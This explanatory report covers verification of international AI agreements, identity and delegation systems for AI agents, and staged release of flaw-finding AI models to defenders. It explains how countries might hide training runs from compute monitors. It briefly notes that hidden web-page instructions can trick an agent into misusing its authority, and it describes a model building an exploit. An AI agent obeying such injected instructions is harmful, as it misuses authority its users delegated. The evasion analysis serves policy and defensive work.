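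These estimates relied on Rainier, the only underground test until then. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that, based on new tests, there might be 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the experts had thought, and therefore many more suspicious events.

The two sides then argued for years about the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Soviet officials came away from two informal talks in 1962, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four. Dean said the figure had been eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven,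 and that April a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western offer believed to be 30 inspections over seven years. In July Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether.

Cheating would still have been possible with either three or seven inspections a year. Suppose there were 100 suspicious events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. The chance of finding a single secret test would be 3% with three inspections and 7% with seven. If ten of the events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but somebody still had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Richards and Zavales call this a political question that governments kept giving to technical experts.

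Politics also mattered more directly. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as spying. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and the US government began preparing for larger underground tests in August 1963, the same month it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) conclude that pressure for testing on both sides shaped the treaty.

Detection improved quickly once governments paid for it. Seismologists got better instruments and learned to compare several kinds of waves, since an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size. By the late 1960s they could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the worldwide network planned in Geneva. Underground testing continued anyway. The Senate approved two 1970s treaties limiting underground explosions only in 1990, after negotiators had added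 detailed verification rules, as van der Vink and Paine recount. Better seismology in 1958 might have made a full ban possible while the leaders wanted one, but ten years later it was not enough to bring one about.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could photograph missile silos and shipyards without anyone crossing a border. The agreements they signed that year to limit missiles and missile defenses relied on this kind of surveillance instead of inspections, and barred each side from interfering with the other's surveillance.

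### What inspectors would check

Satellite photographs can be used to count missiles, but they cannot show what an AI model is able to do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with a missile treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement would reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm.

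Most proposals therefore start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that training a frontier model takes huge computing resources, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. An agreement might ban training runs above a certain size, or require particular tests before a large model goes into wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declarations are true and checking that they are complete.

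Verification would begin with each country declaring where its AI chips are. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the chips and many small sites can train a model together.

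Inspectors would then audit how each data center uses its chips. Suppose one has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what 95% of those hours were used for, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours would fit into six months of unexplained hours. If the run were split across 100 similar data centers, it would fit into two days.

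Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a saved copy at random, repeat the declared training from that point, and check whether the result matches the next copy, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. A developer might still be able to design false code or data that passes this check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

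Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler method that doesn't require access to anyone's code. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates, while chips that answer users need to send out only text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the links between groups. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes. Sending it over a link capped at one megabyte per second would take 23 days, but the same link could carry more than 100,000 words every second. Developers could partly get around this limit by compressing updates or exchanging them less often.

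### What works now and what needs years

The table draws on Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates 20 methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now if countries admit inspectors |
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are | Usable now to support other methods |
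| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of cheating | Usable now, but nobody knows how reliably |
| Restricting links between groups of chips | That the groups are not training a large model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | One version might take under two years to design and test |
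| Repeating parts of a training run | That the run matched its description | Needs more research and a data center both sides trust |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | How much a chip computes, with a way to stop it | Still in research, and would then need new chips |

Most of the methods that are ready require letting people in or getting them to talk, and most of those that would reveal less are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments with enough political will could verify many agreements soon. Baker and colleagues expect that determined countries could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. These methods are also meant for data centers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices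 such as weapons.

The test ban suggests that this work should start before negotiations do. Export controls offer one chance to practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where chips are and who uses them, which could later help monitor a treaty. IFP proposes building a fully verifiable data center. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want countries to build the ability to halt AI development before they agree on whether to use it. They favor a halt, but the same tools could verify a milder agreement.

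### Why an agreement may get harder to keep

Even good inspectors may take months to discover cheating, and an agreement deters cheating only if the other side can still respond by then. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends the hazard model described earlier from one laboratory to two countries and finds that the time to respond shrinks during a pause.

In the main example, one country is six months ahead of another. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances by doing its own research and learning what the leader already knows. This learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so progress from learning slows as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, though it started only six months behind.

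Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which a secret program can do research doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating one year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months, even though the leader's AI is as far ahead as it was when the pause began.

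Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own program and both are back in the race. With a probability *q* of timely discovery, cheating is worth

1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*)

Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of discovering it in time, *q*, is at least 32%. If monitoring uncovers cheating at a monthly rate *m*, and a response would still help for *w* months, then *q* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Halving the time in which a response would still help therefore doubles the rate at which monitoring must uncover cheating.

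Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and complying is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above about 0.056. The time to respond must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
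| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, complying becomes safer and therefore more attractive, so cooperation can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out if the rival is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, because it could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement with that rival at least begin.

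These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can restart immediately, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. A two-month delay in restarting would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If growing compute also helps the leader cheat faster, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

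What a country could gain by cheating also matters. In the example, a follower that cheated from the beginning would still lose the race to the final AI model, because the leader would pass it again after the scheduled restart. Gan assumes, however, that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. The monitoring also only makes cheating not worth the risk, and at the minimum level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

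The payoffs also assume milder risks than the rest of the model. Under the rest of the model's figures, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so at first the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than race against it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The general result is more convincing than any of the dates. If compute keeps growing while AI systems stay the same, a secret program can catch up faster the longer a pause lasts. In this model, if compute were frozen too, the time the program needs to catch up would no longer depend on the length of the pause.

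### Plan A and the case against verification

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains how compliance would be verified. Both governments would supervise the factories that make AI chips, use sales records to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and move those chips to data centers that both can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

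An obvious objection concerns the remaining 1.5%. The follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* discusses its estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect a site with about 10,000 of these chips. Staying below that size would mean spreading the hidden chips over at least 150 sites, which would be hard to keep secret. But the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and researchers have hardly studied how a country could conceal a site.

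Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project of this size would need more than ten years to achieve a decisive advantage. Gan's figure of 12 months is compatible with this because it covers only the time needed to overtake a paused rival. In Gan's example, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and makes most of its initial progress by learning from the leader. A hidden project that learned as easily could therefore overtake the paused models fairly soon and still be many years from superintelligence.

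Training a model on ordinary computers looks less practical than training it on AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

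Inspections can also reveal secrets, as the Soviet Union feared in the 1960s. An inspector who can check a training run may learn how to copy it. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work in a small data center that both sides guard, or measuring only things like power use, but these methods are unfinished. Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring, and adding the loss of secrets would make cooperation end sooner.

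Another criticism of Plan A comes from Tom Davidson, who calls its growing stock of chips "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, either country could quickly switch those chips to building more powerful AI, which is also why Gan's clock runs down. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger. One reply in the discussion of the plan is that a hidden project can copy better algorithms but not chips, so it is safer to let legal projects improve by adding compute while restricting research on algorithms. The choice depends on whether a sudden collapse of the deal or a slow leak of algorithms to hidden projects is the greater danger.

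Better algorithms could eventually make any limit based on chips ineffective. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors looking for large data centers would miss it. The *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, but a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a data center.

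Plan A's supporters expect restrictions to work better because many advances in algorithms depend on large experiments. One participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated that about 90% do, though the project lists the effect of limiting experiments as an open question. A critic in that discussion wanted to ban researchers from sharing any discoveries. The reply was that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It might also leave both governments with an efficient method that either could use in secret.

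Plan A allows for verification to stop working at some point. Astral Codex Ten expects that chips and algorithms will eventually improve so much that a few scattered supercomputers could train a dangerous model, and then neither country could trust the other's declarations. The plan is to use the years before then, and the AI models available in those years, to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

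## Identity systems for people and AI agents

A bank or a website often can't tell whether a message comes from the person it names, an impostor or an AI agent. Email had a version of this problem long before AI, and more than 40 years passed before the largest mail providers required a fix.

### Email without sender checks

The protocol that carries email between servers dates from 1982, and it originally gave the receiving server no way to check the sender's address. This mattered little on a small network of universities and laboratories, but by the mid-2000s most of the world's email was spam, much of it with forged addresses. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 estimate that spam cost American companies and consumers about $20 billion a year.

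Engineers gradually added three checks. Suppose a message appears to come from bank.example.

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework, 2006), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. But SPF looks at a return address that readers don't normally see, so the visible one can still be false.
2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail, 2007), the sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a published one. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signing domain may still differ from the visible one.
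3. DMARC (2012) closes that gap. The domain in the visible address must match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The bank also publishes an instruction to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A criminal who registers bannk.example can pass all three, because they establish which domain sent a message and not whether its owner is honest.

Adoption was slow because email was already widely used without the checks. A provider that rejected all unverified mail would have lost many messages its users wanted, so senders could safely ignore the checks. Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required all three checks from anyone sending them 5,000 or more messages a day.

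Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* show that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. If both figures use the same baseline, about 143 billion still arrived. Google has rejected more of this mail since November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

These numbers show how quickly senders can act when two large providers insist. DKIM had made it possible to sign mail 17 years earlier. The numbers don't measure fraud or spam, and some of the drop came from honest senders who set up the checks.

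### India's identity system before instant payments

India built its identity system before its instant payment network. In 2010 the government began issuing Aadhaar numbers, which are linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The total passed one billion in April 2016, the month India launched the payment network, called the Unified Payments Interface (UPI).

Aadhaar let banks check a new customer's identity with a fingerprint. World Bank surveys found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to about 80% in 2017. UPI handled 18 million payments in its first financial year, 131 billion in the year to March 2024 and 186 billion the following year.

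Reported fraud has been low for a system of this size. The finance ministry counted about 1.34 million UPI fraud cases in the year to March 2024, or roughly one for every 100,000 payments, though many victims probably never report the fraud. Often a caller talks the victim into approving the payment, which no identity check prevents.

It is hard to say how much building Aadhaar first contributed to UPI's success. A UPI payment relies directly on a bank account, a linked phone number and a PIN. Mobile data also became very cheap in 2016, and that November the government withdrew most of the country's banknotes. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, spread at least as fast after 2020 without a new national biometric identity system. Building the identity system first was workable in India, but the biometric database may not have been necessary.

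Aadhaar also did harm. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomized trial covering about 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. Requiring a fingerprint to collect subsidized food did not by itself reduce corruption, but it caused people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to receive about 10% less food. In 2017 an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, died after officials canceled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

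Aadhaar also put people's privacy at risk. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune* paid 500 rupees for a login that revealed the name, address and phone number linked to any Aadhaar number. The agency that runs Aadhaar said the fingerprints and iris scans were safe, and named the reporter in a police complaint. That September the Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare and taxes, but stopped private companies from demanding it.

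### Proving that someone is a person

An Aadhaar number identifies its holder, but many website operators only need to know that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't have many other accounts. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose.

1. The user shows an issuer, such as a passport office, that they are a real person and have no credential from it yet.
2. The issuer signs a secret number stored on the user's phone, without learning the number.
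3. When the user visits a website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to compute a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed secret but not from which one.

The phone always produces the same pseudonym for the same site, so the site can limit each person to one account and keep out someone it has banned. Different sites get unrelated pseudonyms, so if the design works, they can't match their records to find a shared user, even with the issuer's help.

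Adler and colleagues want several organizations to issue credentials, so that no single one controls access. With five issuers, a person could open at most five accounts on a site that allows one per credential, so an operator who wanted 10,000 fake accounts would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people. Such a limit would have been useful in 2017, when an American regulator received nearly 18 million fake comments about internet rules.

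The limit works only if people don't share their credentials. Someone can lend one to an AI agent, and poor people might rent theirs out, much as workers now solve "prove you are human" puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and repeated checks to make sharing harder.

A personhood credential also doesn't prevent impersonation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of his colleagues. The criminals were real people and could have held valid credentials, so Arup needed proof of who was calling.

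The proposal assumes that AI can't appear in person at an office and can't forge the cryptography. The second assumption looks less safe than it did in 2024, given AI's recent results on encryption.

### Linking an agent to someone responsible

A shop may be willing to sell to an AI agent as long as someone is responsible for what the agent does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of an agent that exceeds its user's travel budget or buys something the user had ruled out. To decide who should pay, people need to know which software acted, who authorized it and what they authorized.

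Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish several things that "the agent" can mean: the trained model, the agent that someone has configured with instructions and tools, the copy running at the moment, and the authority that a person or company has given it. An agent's description of itself is little help in identifying who directed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an intruder that appears in a network's logs as a version of Claude. Even if that is accurate, Anthropic may not have ordered the intrusion, since a customer could have been running the model.

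Signed permissions would be better evidence. Suppose Ana signs a permission for an agent to spend up to $800 on a trip by Friday. The agent passes the hotel booking to a second agent, with a signed permission to spend $300 on hotels only. The hotel checks both signatures and can trace the booking back to Ana's permission. No agent can pass on more authority than it received.

OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account in another, handles the first step of delegation well. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking a longer chain of delegation.

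Even a perfect chain wouldn't make the agent reliable. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into misusing its authority, and the hotel would still see valid signatures. Criminals can also authorize agents, using stolen identities or their own.

Many companies haven't taken the first step of giving AI agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organizations had done so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, says its members have reported that some insurance companies' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a decision turns out to be unauthorized, the company can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the adjuster was responsible.

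### Muse and Dots arrive before the standards

Meta launched Muse, an agent that can browse, send email and shop, in the United States on September 8, 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports its growth by late October. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, on September 29 and let some American subscribers pay through them starting November 13. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI to spend their money, so far fewer people may shop this way than have accounts.

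Both companies bundled some safeguards with their agents. Each Muse agent runs on a separate virtual machine, and a second program must approve anything the agent sends to the internet, according to Rijo's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026). Muse pays with a card number that works only once. Meta asks users to approve every purchase, even at a shop they have already connected, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Dots pay with a token in place of the card number, and users approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint.

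The missing safeguard is a shared way for shops to recognize an agent and check its authority. Rijo reports that merchants can't tell Muse from an unwanted bot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to avoid blocking agents by accident and says payment and risk systems need to recognize agents' legitimate purchases. Some retailers ban agents altogether. As with early email, each company protects its own users without a common check across the network.

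Several payment protocols could provide an identity system for AI agents. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" describing what the agent may buy. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, the agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognize it. But a shop benefits only if the agents that visit it use a protocol it supports, and there are already several. Muse has three ways to check out, one of which uses another protocol for shops on Shopify.

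General standards are further behind. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents. In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and judged only one ready for production. That one establishes which software is running but not what the software may do.

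NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, found that people were commonly sharing their own passwords with agents, and that work on tying an agent to a consumer's identity was in its "early phases". In October, NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Flanagan wrote on December 1 that internet engineers who had recently met in San Francisco were still debating what an agent identifier should refer to.

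The European Union's digital identity wallets won't fill the gap soon. These phone apps let people prove their identity or show documents such as a driving license. Every member state was supposed to offer one by December 24, 2026, and three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

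The EU's digital identity wallets would have helped only indirectly, even if they had arrived on time. Otsuka and colleagues note that the EU designed them for citizens, not AI agents. A person could use a wallet to sign a permission for an agent, but shops would still need a standard way to read that permission.

### Measured harm and feared harm

The harm from unverified email is well documented, and so are some large campaigns by fake people. The evidence on consumer agents is mostly about exposure to risk. Surveys and members' reports show that many organizations couldn't trace an agent's mistake, but they don't measure how often such mistakes have cost anyone money. There are no good public figures yet on losses from Muse or Dots that better identification would have prevented.

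So far those losses may well be small, because users approve each purchase and can dispute a charge. Suppose 10 million people are each asked to approve one purchase a week, one purchase in 10,000 is wrong, and users miss half of the wrong ones. Then 500 unwanted purchases would go through each week, most of them refundable.

This protection could weaken. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI also expects to let users delegate more over time. An agent that buys without asking the user needs a much better record of its authority. The larger fears, such as swarms of agents posing as independent people or harm that nobody can trace to an owner, are plausible but remain forecasts.

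### The civil-liberties objection

Identity systems are among the safeguards that can also be used as tools of control. Anonymity has long protected dissidents and whistleblowers, and in 1995 the US Supreme Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Once everyone has a credential they can show in a second, any website can demand it. Opponents can point to Aadhaar, India's identity system, which began as a voluntary scheme, but by 2017 Indians needed it to file taxes and, in many places, to collect food.

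A credential can become compulsory without a law requiring it. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy agents to volunteer proof that a real person is behind them, until an agent without it looks suspicious. People without a credential would come under suspicion too, so a refugee or government critic with good reason to avoid the system would look like a bot. An issuer that canceled a person's credential could cut them off from work, banking and public debate at once. About 850 million people already lack an official identity document.

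Agents also make surveillance more revealing. Flanagan gives the example of someone looking for a flight. Their browsing history might show only that they visited airline websites, but their request to an agent could reveal that they have a medical condition and are travelling to a job interview they want to keep secret from their employer. Companies could piece these details together if the same identifier followed the agent from site to site.

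The sponsors of these systems also attract suspicion. Several of Adler's coauthors worked for OpenAI or Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, a company that scans people's irises to establish that each user is a unique person. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in the country.

Privacy-preserving designs address part of this objection. Personhood credentials don't need biometrics, and unlinkable pseudonyms would stop an issuer from tracking its users across the internet. Flanagan points out that a shop can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. EU law requires the wallets to let people reveal one fact at a time, such as being over 18, without giving their date of birth.

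Whether such promises hold depends on the technical design. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned EU identity wallets used ordinary digital signatures, which stay the same each time a person shows the credential. Two websites could compare signatures and discover they had the same visitor. Giving each person a batch of single-use credentials prevents that, but the issuer still knows who received each one and could identify the visitor if a website cooperated. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials, which produce a fresh proof each time. In September 2026 digital rights groups were still warning that the wallets' safeguards weren't ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

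Complete anonymity also conflicts with liability, because someone harmed by an agent can't sue a pseudonym. One compromise is to split the record linking each pseudonym to a person between two independent organizations, which would combine their halves only under a court order. This makes casual tracking harder but gives little protection against a government that controls both organizations and the courts.

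Cryptography can't stop a website from demanding a credential, or help someone who can't get one. That requires laws that preserve another means of access, as India's food program needed for people whose fingerprints or paperwork failed.

Concern for civil liberties is partly a reason to have privacy-preserving identity systems ready early. Adler and colleagues fear that if AI-driven fraud surges before then, institutions will fall back on checks that tie people's legal names to everything they do online. Age checks have already shown the risk of collecting identity documents. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord reported that hackers who broke into a contractor's system may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

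## Giving defenders powerful AI before attackers have it

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to find software flaws, so nobody can build the defensive tool before the offensive one. But a model's developer can choose who gets it first. Under staged access, the developer releases a capability to vetted users, often defenders, before opening it to everyone.

Developers started giving defenders powerful AI before attackers had it on a large scale in 2026, because the models had improved quickly. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The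 model found another in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw was in the code, not the mathematics of the encryption, so a patch could fix it. The model built a working exploit that would have let an attacker forge a security certificate and make a fake bank website look genuine. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* explains what happens after the model finds such a flaw.

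1. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists.
2. They send a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.
3. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
4. Users install it. With a library like wolfSSL, manufacturers first have to build the new version into their own products.

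The maintainers of wolfSSL had released a patch by late May. According to the totals on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), most of the other flaws its models found in open-source software do not yet have a released patch.

| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
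| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 629 |

The first big drop-off is at review, where outside firms had not looked at five-sixths of the possible flaws. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that it knows are real. It sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, partly because some maintainers asked for everything at once.

The second loss occurs at patching. Only about one in eight reported flaws had been patched. In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average excludes flaws that remain unpatched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

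Releasing a patch then starts another race, between attackers and the people who need to install it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, see what changed and work out how to attack computers that still run the old one. Attackers don't need a frontier model for this, so having better AI gives defenders little protection at this stage. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026) reports that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. Installing patches is much slower. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

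Even a well-staffed company can lose track of whether its patches have been deployed. *The defender's window is closing* describes a security drive in which more than 250 people at OpenAI used AI to find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. Follow-up checks showed that some approved patches were not yet running everywhere.

### The programs of 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving its Mythos Preview model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

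In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need this kind of AI.

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the safeguards work, Anthropic can release a model widely without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals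 and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

OpenAI has also vetted users for its cyber models, but has given access to a broader group. It gave one model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to companies and to government testers in the United States and Britain. Its current program, Daybreak, offers defenders more permissive models after stronger identity checks. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

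OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". The blueprint recommends that governments require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure their systems, and that governments fund better defenses. It also lists old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which a model that is better at finding flaws does not solve by itself.

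### What the programs had achieved by November

The number of known security flaws rose sharply in 2026. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total.

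Companies that fix their own code have kept up best. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

The results for open-source software are much weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 had been reported but not marked as fixed (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

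VulnCheck's figure of 217 and the dashboard's 629 differ because they are based on different definitions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the larger figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. It is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have a patch. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of its analysis. Even by the larger figure, though, most reported flaws still have no patch. In May, a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's totals as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Since then, the share with a patch has doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

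VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because maintainers patched many of these flaws before attackers knew about them, which is the purpose of the program. The unpatched flaws will be better evidence, since attackers with similar models should start finding them if the flaws are useful to them.

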